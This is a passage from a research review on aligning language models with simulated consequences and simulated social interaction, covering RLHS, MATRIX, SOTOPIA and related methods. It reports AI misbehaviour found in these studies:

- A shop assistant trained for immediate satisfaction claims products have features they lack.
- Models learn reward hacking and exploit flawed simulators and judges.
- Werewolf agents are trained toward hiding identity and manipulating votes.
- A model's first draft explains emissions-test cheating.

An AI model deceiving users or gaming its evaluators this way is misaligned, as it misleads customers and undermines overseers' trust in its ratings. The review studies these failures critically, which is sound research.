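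Sel and colleagues have a theorem of their own, and it gives a more sober view of simulation. Let $G$ be the overall value of an outcome for everyone involved, and let the model imagine $n$ independent outcomes of an action. For any $t > 0$, the average value of these outcomes differs from the true expected value by less than

$$\lVert G \rVert_\infty D_{\mathrm{TV}} + t$$

with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/(nt^2)$. Here $\lVert G \rVert_\infty$ is the largest size that $G$ can have, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the imagined values, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how far the model's idea of what might happen is from reality. Imagining more outcomes reduces the random error, but leaves $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ as it was. A model that has the wrong idea of how night-shift workers live will still have it after a thousand scenes.

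### From individuals to whole populations

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to MATRIX, extends the simulation from minutes to years. A model projects chains of events that could follow from a piece of advice and labels each event with its likelihood, severity and time frame. For the most likely and most serious events, it names the population groups affected, such as small business owners or rural communities, and describes their concerns. The model then revises the advice and is trained towards the revised answers with direct preference optimization. Unlike the characters in MATRIX, these groups never act or respond to one another.

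In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini projected the events for Wizard-Vicuna, a less thoroughly trained open model, so some of the gain may be distillation. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini both project the events and write the answers, without any training, and compared its answers with those from a debate between several agents. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o judged the answers based on projected events better in 61% of cases and the debate's answers better in 18%. On a set that includes long, deceptive prompts, the lead narrowed to 50% against 39%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts make consequences harder to project.

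Sun and colleagues also tried a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which an engineer wants software that recognises an emissions test and adjusts the engine. The model's first draft explained how to build it. The model then projected events that included an official investigation and public outcry, and its revised answer advised strongly against the plan. The researchers had removed names and dates so that the model could not draw on the history, but the example is weak evidence of foresight because a model that has read about the scandal could easily recognise the scheme without them.

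### Who is left out?

Leaving someone out of a simulation can reverse its result. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, provide a way to see this. They start from contractualism, the view that people with different values can find out what to do by asking what they would all agree to under fair conditions. One formal version picks the arrangement $x$ with the largest product of everyone's gains over having no agreement:

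$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Suppose a fair washing-up rota gives the user a gain of 3, the flatmate 2 and a third flatmate 1, for a product of 6. Another deal leaves all the washing-up to the third flatmate and gives gains of 4, 4 and 0, for a product of 0. If the model omits the third flatmate, the products are 6 and 16, so the unfair deal scores higher.

Levine and colleagues tested simulated bargaining on 240 decisions that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a colleague, is out of reach. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone concerned. Models that simulated a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers but used the most text, while models that applied rules did badly on the cases where an exception made sense. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers by the same contractualist standard, so the results show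 that models can reason this way when told to, but don't provide independent evidence that the conclusions are right. The cases also already included the affected people, so the models didn't have to identify them.

In MATRIX, the model has to identify the people its answer would affect. Pang and colleagues instruct it to include frontline workers, managers, government officials and ordinary civilians, which suits a question about public policy better than a quarrel between flatmates over dishes. Even the bank scene has no customer in it, although customers' money is at stake and the notes mention their distress. The request for criticism covers harm to the person who asked the question, but harm to anyone else counts only if the model sees a conflict with "societal values", so humiliating a flatmate might not count.

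Without such instructions, models often overlook people altogether. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave 100 everyday dilemmas to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with the usual request to think step by step. In 15% to 31% of cases, the reasoning named at most one person or group with a stake in the decision. A prompt that told the models to list those affected, among other things, cut this to about 1% or less. Sel and colleagues report that their method identified stakeholders with over 90% accuracy, as judged by GPT-4 against human annotations of short social situations. It seems that models can usually name the obvious people when told to.

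Less obvious stakeholders are harder to identify, and there can be many of them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a study of safety engineering, identified 20 potential stakeholders for a single app, including local businesses and organisations that manage trails. Its prompts explicitly encourage a model to think of indirect and less common stakeholders. MATRIX allows at most four roles, so its scene would leave out most of those 20.

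Including affected people as characters in the scene does not guarantee that the model represents them fairly either. *Narration-of-Thought* also includes a debate between three simulated stakeholders, in which a moderator combines their demands into one proposal. Across five dilemmas, all three stakeholders accepted the proposal in 95% of the debates that reached a vote. Cooper and Velásquez warn that such convergence "is not stakeholder consent", and real people might well accept such proposals less often. Real people also disagree within groups. In data used by *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), six or seven members of the public rated each of 234 scenarios for qualities such as severity and plausibility. The average reliability of their ratings was 0.07, where 1 would mean full agreement. A single character who speaks for ordinary civilians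 would hide nearly all of that variation.

There is also no established way to check how well a model plays a particular role, according to *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025), which suggests combining simulation with methods that involve real stakeholders. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises designers to identify early on the people with the most at stake and involve them throughout, since nobody can list everyone a system affects. For example, a system that helps doctors write clinical notes also affects patients, their families and insurers.

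## Is feedback better when the evaluator first sees simulated consequences?

MATRIX predicts consequences to revise an answer. Researchers can also show predicted consequences to the evaluator who rates the answer, because advice often proves good or bad only after someone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary preference training requires evaluators to predict what will happen if the user follows the advice, and then decide how good that would be. The advice itself influences the prediction, so a model can earn a high rating just by raising the evaluator's hopes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

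### Before and after a purchase

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A ($1,860) and option C ($1,438) have it. Option B costs $1,010, but the shop's data don't specify its resolution. An assistant model trained on immediate feedback claims that B has 8K resolution, and the customer chooses it.

Suppose that B arrives and lacks the feature. The table compares this advice with honest advice, using invented ratings from 1 to 5.

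| Advice | Purchase | Rating before delivery | Rating after delivery | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B has 8K and is the cheapest" | B | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| "C is the cheapest with confirmed 8K" | C | 4 | 5 | 1 |

True utility, Liang and colleagues' measure of how well the customer did, is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying A would score 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. Training favours the false claim when it uses the earlier ratings and the honest answer when it uses the later ones.

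Immediate feedback can make such false claims very common. In a separate paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B shop assistant before and after training for immediate satisfaction. When the data showed that a product lacked the desired feature, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the data didn't show whether it had the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal probabilities suggest that after training it was less likely to report the facts but no worse at identifying them.

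### How RLHS works

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating until after the customer's decision. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, simulates the outcome and gives the feedback. The assistant being trained is a smaller model, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B.

The assistant can see all the product data, while the simulated customer has to ask about features. After the conversation, the customer reasons step by step and chooses one of three products or none. The customer then learns how the purchase turned out. With partial hindsight, the customer gets limited information, such as whether the purchased product has the required feature, and with oracle hindsight, all the outcome information. Finally, the customer compares the service with a second shop's and picks the better one.

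These choices are ordinary preference pairs, which Liang and colleagues used both to train a reward model for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and to train the assistant directly with DPO. For each task and assistant, they collected 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. The comparison models, which they label RLHF, also learned from a simulated customer, but that customer chose before seeing any outcome. The experiments therefore test the timing of the feedback rather than comparing human feedback with AI feedback.

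In the first version of Liang and colleagues' paper, the system tells the customer the true outcome. In the later version, a world model, which predicts what will happen, simulates the outcome. There is little to predict in a shop with complete product data, so the experiments are better evidence that showing evaluators the outcome improves feedback than that a model can foresee it.

### Three kinds of advice

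Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In every scenario the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

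| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, and would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback prevented most of this harm, but the resulting average of 0.18 is only modestly better than buying nothing. Even a perfect assistant would average less than 1, because in some scenarios no product is suitable.

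With Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks, while RLHS raised utility. Some of the effect carried over to unrelated tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, training on immediate feedback from the shop cut question-answering accuracy from 57% to 50%, while accuracy after RLHS was 58%.

### The human study

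Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use Llama-3-8B shop assistants trained with DPO. In each of ten scenarios from the test set, ten people used the assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often they regretted the purchase.

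| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The paper's first version also reports that the assistants' rate of false claims across the ten scenarios was 80% after training on immediate feedback and 0% after RLHS.

The first row of the table is perhaps the most important. People rated the two assistants almost the same before they knew the outcome, so immediate ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one.

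The differences in the later ratings and in utility are far too large to be chance variation among participants. But the study used only ten scenarios with pre-written replies, which is a small sample of what an assistant might say. The typical session took about five minutes, and no participant actually bought and used a television.

### The theoretical argument

Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $s$ the state of the world, including what the television can actually do. Write $EU(s,z)$ for the utility the customer can expect, given how someone in that state of mind will act. Immediate feedback is based on

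$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)]$$

where $b$ stands for the customer's beliefs. Hindsight feedback replaces these with the world model's prediction $P^W$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[EU(s,z)]$$

In both cases the conversation affects what the customer buys. With immediate feedback, it also affects what the customer expects the product to be like.

Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if not. After hearing the assistant's assurances, the customer thinks there is a 90% chance that it does, so they expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chance is 30% under the world model, the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The assistant can raise the customer's estimate by giving stronger assurances, but this doesn't raise the estimate from the world model.

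Simulating consequences only works if the assistant's claims don't influence the world model, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. This is easy in a shop, where a television's resolution doesn't depend on what anybody says about it, but harder when the assistant's words cause the outcome. To predict how a flatmate will react to a message about the washing-up, the world model needs the message in its prompt. A developer could still leave out the assistant's promise that the message will be well received, but the assistant might learn to write messages that please simulated flatmates more than real ones.

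Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each further step into the future counts $\gamma < 1$ times as much as the one before, then looking $N$ steps ahead measures the difference in utility between two assistants with an error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards from −1 to 1, the limit is about 6.3 for ten steps and 0.09 for fifty. So if an evaluator follows the preference formula used in ordinary preference training, their choices after seeing enough steps come close to those of someone who sees the entire future. But the limit covers only the consequences that the simulation cuts off, and assumes that the simulated ones are correct.

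### Wrong or missing consequences

One experiment suggests that RLHS can work with a weaker simulator. When Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes for its own training with PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the much larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. This is encouraging, but the simulated outcome, whether a product has a feature, is very simple.

Even an accurate outcome can leave out something important. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got the adjustable racks, but never learned that they could have saved $180. Partial hindsight doesn't reveal the options that the customer didn't choose, so it gives the assistant little reason to mention them.

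Hiding the conversation stops the assistant from talking the simulator into an error, but the assistant can still benefit from errors the simulator already makes. If the simulator overrates a brand, training will favour recommending that brand, even if the assistant never makes a false claim. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this problem for reinforcement learning in general, and calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the real order is the reverse. Apart from degenerate cases, when an agent can vary its behaviour freely, any simulator that doesn't rank all behaviours exactly as reality does will reverse at least one pair. Limiting the agent to a finite list of behaviours doesn't always prevent this.

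The theorem doesn't establish that training will find the reversed pair or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping a relaxed guarantee against exploitation. By contrast, Liang and colleagues' result favours looking as far ahead as possible. With an imperfect simulator, an intermediate distance is probably best.

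A simulator that works well at first may also become less reliable during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) compared a fixed model for predicting rewards with one updated several times. The two gave similarly useful feedback early on, but the fixed model's feedback got worse as the model in training changed.

Preference training can make a simulator less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a language model that predicted the probability of a hazard to within 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons between outcomes moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that never occur, and safe actions were then held back. Training on the outcomes themselves kept this figure to 1.4 points or less. It therefore seems safer to train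 a simulator on records of what happened than on judgments of which story is more realistic.

### Consequences that take longer

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query may not capture a process with many stages. Advice to leave a job, for instance, can affect someone's income, health and marriage, which affect one another. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) points out that errors also accumulate over long simulations. If each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, a chain of ten steps has a 35% chance of being right throughout.

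Sun and colleagues use a model to project chains of events beyond a single query, extending them until they reach a set depth or any further event seems unlikely. To test this, they collected 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to harm later, and report an improvement of more than 20%. The test measures awareness of possible harm, which a model can show without predicting correctly what will happen.

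*E2SIM* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracks a simulated person and their surroundings over time, so that an action can have a delayed effect. In one 60-day simulation, it produced more storylines that an evaluator judged meaningful, and fewer near-duplicate actions, than four simpler methods. The authors suggest that it could be used to train assistants in the future. However, coherent storylines could still be wrong about how real people's lives turn out.

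*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that flattering reassurance can comfort someone now but weaken their ability to resolve conflicts later. Even with a better simulator, developers have to make a value judgment about whose welfare counts and over what period.

Evaluators can also wait for real consequences. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's advice immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight participants, who gave second ratings for 71 of them. When trust changed, it usually fell, and participants attributed the changes to checking the advice or revisiting their options, not to the passage of time alone. The sample is tiny, and a related event doesn't prove that someone followed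 the advice, but the direction of the changes matches what Liang and colleagues found in their shop.

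## How does training work when the scene is a whole conversation?

In a conversation, the result of a remark can come many turns later. Suppose the user in the washing-up quarrel talks to the flatmate in person, and after ten turns they agree on a rota. The agreement comes at the end, but training has to adjust individual remarks. An early question may have calmed the flatmate, a sarcastic aside may have nearly ended the talk, and an offer to swap days may have settled it. Working out how much each turn contributed is called credit assignment.

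In mathematics or programming, a correct result usually requires correct steps. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sotopia-RL* that this link is looser in conversation. In a negotiation, for example, a misleading claim can help to secure a better deal. The same remark may also persuade one person and annoy another.

### The SOTOPIA environment

Much of this research uses SOTOPIA, a text environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to test social skills. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lists three training methods that were validated only on SOTOPIA.

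SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Each character has a personality, an occupation and a secret. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. They alternate for at most 20 turns, and on each turn they can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave.

A judge, either a person or GPT-4, then scores each character on seven scales. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained run from 0 to 10, while relationship and financial benefit run from −5 to 5. Secrets and social rules run from −10 to 0 because Zhou and colleagues expect characters to keep secrets and follow rules, and give no bonus for doing so. GPT-4's scores agreed best with human raters' scores on goal completion, finances and relationships. The correlation was only 0.22 for secrets and 0.33 for social rules.

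### Training on successful conversations

SOTOPIA-π, by Wang and colleagues, uses this environment to generate training data for Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 first writes new tasks from keywords in collections of everyday social situations and norms. In one task, two friends on a road trip have packed no food. One wants to drive on and forage, and the other wants to turn back or find a town. Each round of training uses 100 such tasks, with ten pairs of characters per task, and nobody checks the tasks by hand.

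The conversations come from two sources. In behaviour cloning, GPT-4 plays both characters and Mistral-7B learns to imitate it. In self-reinforcement, two copies of the model in training talk to each other, and the model learns from the best conversations. Wang and colleagues select conversations by GPT-4's goal ratings and ignore the other six scales. For self-reinforcement, they keep the top 20% of conversations within each task, because a single pass mark worked badly across tasks of different difficulty.

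Every turn of a selected conversation becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. The input is the scenario, the character's profile and goal, and the conversation so far, and the model learns to produce the character's next move. This avoids credit assignment by treating every turn of a successful conversation as worth copying, so the model would learn unhelpful turns, such as a sarcastic aside, along with helpful ones, such as proposing a rota.

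In the tests, each model talked to GPT-3.5. The table gives goal completion in 28 conversations on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest tasks.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

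The best 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly as high as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was the rater. Human raters also saw an improvement, but they scored the model about a point below GPT-4.

The near tie also depends on a small sample. When GPT-4 rated 140 conversations on the same hard tasks, it gave the best model 5.34 and itself 5.92. In that larger sample, adding self-reinforcement to cloning raised the score by only 0.09, compared with 0.89 in the table. There is therefore only weak evidence that the model learns much from its own conversations after it has copied GPT-4's.

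### Why the judge and the humans drifted apart

Wang and colleagues observed that the gap grew as they trained on GPT-4's ratings. Selection alone would produce some of this. Write the judge's score as $J = H + e$, where $H$ is the score that people would give and $e$ is the judge's error. If both vary independently along bell curves, and the error averages zero, then the expected error in a conversation with score $J$ is

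$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid J] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(J - \bar{J})$$

where $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the two parts and $\bar{J}$ is the average score. If error accounts for a quarter of the variance, then a quarter of the selected conversations' apparent advantage is error. The model learns to repeat whatever caused it, for instance a warm closing speech about an agreement that the characters never quite reached. When GPT-4 judges the trained model, it makes the same mistakes again. From the untrained model to the best one, GPT-4's rating rose by 2.46 points and the human rating by 1.40, so people did not see about 43% of the gain.

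Most of the widening came with behaviour cloning, which used conversations that GPT-4 both wrote and selected. GPT-4 may rate its own style too highly, but this can't be the full explanation, because it overrated its own play by only 0.64. Perhaps Mistral-7B learned the style of a GPT-4 negotiation more easily than the judgment behind it. The correlation between the two sets of ratings also fell, from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 for the best one, though 28 conversations are too few to measure the drop precisely. If the drop is real, subtracting a constant from GPT-4's scores would not fix the problem.

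The human raters also scored the other side of each conversation. GPT-3.5 scored 2.98 on its own goals when paired with the untrained model and 5.55 when paired with the best trained one, which was higher than the trained model's own score. When paired with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 scored only 3.64. Training a model to pursue its own goals here produced one that reached agreements, often on terms that suited the other party, rather than one that bargained ruthlessly.

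### Safety and general knowledge

Wang and colleagues tested safety with a single task, using nine conversations per model. One character wants to injure a third person, and the other wants to express dislike of that person but prevent violence. When playing the would-be attacker, the untrained model stated an intention to injure in every conversation. The best of the trained models did so in 44%, the same as GPT-4, and its average number of toxic words fell from 3.6 to 0.9. When playing the peacemaker, it talked the other character out of violence every time, compared with 11% before training.

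Wang and colleagues were surprised that the model became safer without any safety training. But the models trained by cloning alone or self-reinforcement alone still stated an intention to injure every time, and used more toxic words than the untrained model. The benefit appeared only when the two methods were combined, in nine conversations on one task, so it could easily be due to chance. The human ratings on the 14 hard tasks are better evidence. The best model's score for social rules improved from −1.57 to −0.46, and its relationship score from −0.64 to 1.27.

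General knowledge held up fairly well. The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, was 49.2% before training and 48.6% for the best trained model. Training with self-reinforcement alone lowered it to 43.5%.

### Sharing credit after the fact

Reinforcement learning can give each turn its own reward. In Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and gives every utterance a contribution score from 0 to 1. The reward for utterance $t$ is

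$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the goal score for the whole conversation and $A_t$ is the utterance's contribution. Yu and colleagues compared this rule, which they call direct attribution, with three others. The table applies all four to an invented washing-up conversation with $G = 9$, in which the question contributes 0.5, the aside 0 and the rota 1. The last column is the goal score that Yu and colleagues measured on the hard tasks after training with each rule.

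| Rule | Question | Sarcastic aside | Rota | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every turn gets the full score | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.61 |
| Singular: one turn gets it all | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6.64 |
| Scaled: the turns divide it up | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6.74 |
| Direct: each turn gets its own share | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | 7.21 |

The model scored 6.76 after training on GPT-4o's conversations, before any reinforcement learning. Compared with that baseline, uniform credit lowered the score, and only direct attribution clearly raised it.

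Training requires a reward before the conversation ends, so Yu and colleagues train a reward model to predict, from a partial conversation, the scores given after it ends. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes several possible next utterances, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The final version averages credit for reaching the goal, improving the relationship and gaining knowledge, and it scored 7.81.

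Hindsight mattered a great deal. When the labelling model saw only the earlier part of the conversation, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below its starting point. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant also improved when feedback came after the outcome, but the two kinds of hindsight affect honesty differently. A customer who learns that the television lacks 8K resolution gives a lower rating to the assistant that lied about it, whereas a labelling model that credits remarks that helped the speaker win would also credit a successful lie.

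Yu and colleagues argue that their method goes beyond distillation because the trained model outscored GPT-4o on the hard tasks, 7.17 to 6.97, when each talked to GPT-4o. They reason that pure imitation could at best produce a tie. However, GPT-4o also supplied the rewards and judged the result, and a model trained on a judge's rewards can outscore that judge without being better at the task. Four other language models used as judges also preferred the trained model to its starting point, which makes this explanation less likely, although language models may share the same biases.

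Human ratings give a more modest picture. The table covers the hard tasks, with a behaviour-cloned model as the other speaker.

| Method | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Direct attribution, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Full Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 points but human ratings by only 0.09. The trained model's average utterance had also grown from 37 words to 77, which may have raised GPT-4o's ratings more than the human ones. But the two sets of ratings correlated more closely for the full method (0.87) than for SOTOPIA-π (0.67), so GPT-4o's ratings were still a good guide to which of the full method's conversations were better.

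### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to play everyone in a conversation and learn from all the roles at once. Its system, OMAR, gives each copy of the model a role. Every turn, it collects one utterance from each copy and adds them all to the shared history before the next turn, so the participants in effect speak simultaneously. At the end of the conversation, each role receives its own reward, which in SOTOPIA is an aggregate of GPT-5's scores on all seven scales.

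OMAR assigns credit without asking a language model what each turn contributed. A value network, trained alongside the model, predicts the final reward from the conversation so far. In simplified form, the credit for turn $t$ of $T$ is

$$A_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} R - V_t$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $V_t$ is the prediction at that turn, and $\gamma$, here 0.9, reduces the reward for each turn that separates it from the end. Suppose that a conversation of five turns ends with a reward of 8. The first turn's share is 8 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 5.2, so if the network predicted 4, the turn gets a credit of 1.2. The fourth turn's share is 7.2, and if the prediction there was 8, its credit is −0.8. The actual method also draws on the predictions at later turns.

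OMAR then treats each turn's credit as a reward at the end of that turn and spreads it over the turn's tokens (words and parts of words). Without these two levels, five turns of 60 tokens each would form a single chain of 300 steps, and estimates of credit over such long chains vary greatly. With them, OMAR only has to carry the final reward back over five turns, and then each turn's credit back over 60 tokens.

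Average scores are a poor measure of progress when a model plays both buyer and seller, because one side's gain is often the other's loss. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the trained model talk to the original Qwen2.5-7B in 100 conversations. The trained model did moderately better on the scales used in training and much better on five new ones, such as compromise seeking and empathy. It also did better than the Sotopia-RL model. However, GPT-5, whose scores OMAR had trained on, also judged these tests, and there were no human ratings.

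One of the new scales rewards promises that help settle the matter at hand. In one example, a character suggests fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The simulation ends that evening, so the character never has to keep the promise.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Players got a reward of 1 if their team won and 0 if it lost, with a reduction for being eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played as the werewolves. Werewolves that survived had hidden their identity in 59% of cases and manipulated votes in 43%, compared with 35% and 26% for those eliminated. The researchers count both behaviours as social intelligence.

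Rewards at the end of a conversation also led to reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing what its developers intended. In Werewolf, one team always wins, even if everybody plays badly, so training can reinforce nonsense. The models repeated the game's instructions, copied other players and mixed languages. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, which for Werewolf used games played by human experts. They also had GPT-5 check every utterance, removed the reward from any turn that failed, and stopped training when the problems became severe. Without these measures, training broke down. The researchers' conclusion that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision needs qualifying, since the training relied on human examples and a much stronger model.

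### Whole societies as sources of data

Larger simulations can supply training data without anyone scoring how the characters treat one another. Tang, Pang and colleagues, the group behind MATRIX, later built a much bigger simulator of the same name, which they describe in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation* (2024). The new simulator has 1,000 agents based on anonymised profiles from the social network X, each with life goals and a plan for reaching them. It groups agents with similar profiles, and a modulator in each group controls which agents hear about what.

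A second component, MATRIX-Gen, turns the resulting scenes into requests that a user might make. In one scene, an IT manager takes a data science course and analyses data about cars. MATRIX-Gen turns this into a technical question about predicting fuel consumption, which a language model then answers. The scene is used to come up with realistic questions, so there is no need to assign credit to its individual turns.

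Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on such data and tested them mainly on following instructions, mathematics and programming. With 20,000 examples, their Llama model scored 22.7% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, while Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 20.6% after training on more than 10 million. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct had played the agents and written the questions and answers, so the new model benefited indirectly from Meta's larger dataset. Still, simulations in which similar agents communicated produced better training data than those with random communication or none, so the interaction seems to have helped.

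*Agentopia* (2026) comes closer to learning from social life by simulating 100 agents who pursue goals and form relationships over ten simulated years. Luo (2026), who built a smaller version in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, reports that the agents plan each week, arrange meetings, carry out activities and review how things went. They keep weekly diaries, and the simulation tracks their vitality and four kinds of fulfilment, including mood. The life reward, a measure of an agent's well-being, determines which simulated experiences become training data. This selection, called rejection sampling, resembles the filtering in SOTOPIA-π, but a good year has far more possible causes than a good conversation.

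After training, the model's overall score on CoSER, a role-playing test, rose by 15.6%. Its score for humanlike behaviour rose by 23.7%, and its score for fidelity to the character rose by 16.4%. A summary of *Agentopia* adds that 24.2% more of their peers respected the trained agents and 15.9% more liked them. Those peers are also language models, which *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) says *Agentopia* acknowledges as a limitation.

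One full run takes 13.7 billion tokens, and versions that use fewer tokens lose quality. Luo ran five agents on an 8-billion-parameter model for about a year of simulated time but did not train on the results. Around 10% of the activity records had missing entries, and 14% to 18% of the complete descriptions of solo activities were exact duplicates.

### Social skill and good values

The systems reward quite different things, and most of the rewards concern the speaker's own success.

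| System | What training rewards or selects for | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | Reaching one's own goal | Social skills, one safety task, general knowledge |
| Sotopia-RL | Own goal, relationship, knowledge gained | Social skills, toxicity, moral judgment |
| OMAR | All seven SOTOPIA scales, or winning at Werewolf | Social skills, win rate |
| MATRIX-Gen | Realistic requests with good answers | Instructions, mathematics, programming, safety |
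| Agentopia | The agent's own well-being | Well-being, popularity, role-playing |

Skill and good values overlap. The human ratings of SOTOPIA-π suggest that practice at reaching goals can improve the manners of a model with weak social skills. A considerate flatmate has to listen, propose a workable rota and keep the conversation going, but a fraudster needs many of the same abilities.

Sotopia-RL's average score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61 across all 90 scenarios while its goal score rose. With other weightings of the reward, the secrets score fell as far as −1.31. Tests of toxicity and moral judgment showed no harm from training, but neither involves a long negotiation in which the model has something to gain. Yu and colleagues themselves warn that current tests may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

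Adding ethical scales to the reward, as OMAR does, helps only if they are weighted heavily enough. If a lie raises the goal completion score from 5 to 9 and lowers the social rules score by 3, it still increases the total reward under equal weighting. The judge also has to detect the lie, and GPT-4's ratings of rules and secrets were among those that agreed least with human ratings.

A reward for reaching goals also favours bad behaviour when the goals are bad. In Wang and colleagues' safety task, the best outcome is for the would-be attacker to fail. If the training set had included that task, the filter would have favoured the conversations in which the attacker came closest to succeeding.

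## What do these methods improve over ordinary preference training?

Stable Alignment and MATRIX beat ordinary preference training in nearly all of their developers' tests. But most of those tests compare training algorithms or ways of criticising an answer, so they provide little evidence about whether simulated reactions are better than human ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

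### The same data, different algorithms

Liu and colleagues tested Stable Alignment on 200 questions from Anthropic's dataset that had not appeared in the simulation. People rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted social values. An adversarial version of the test added a harmful answer to the end of each question, which can lead the model to continue in the same way. All the alignment methods in the table used data from SANDBOX and models descended from LLaMA-7B.

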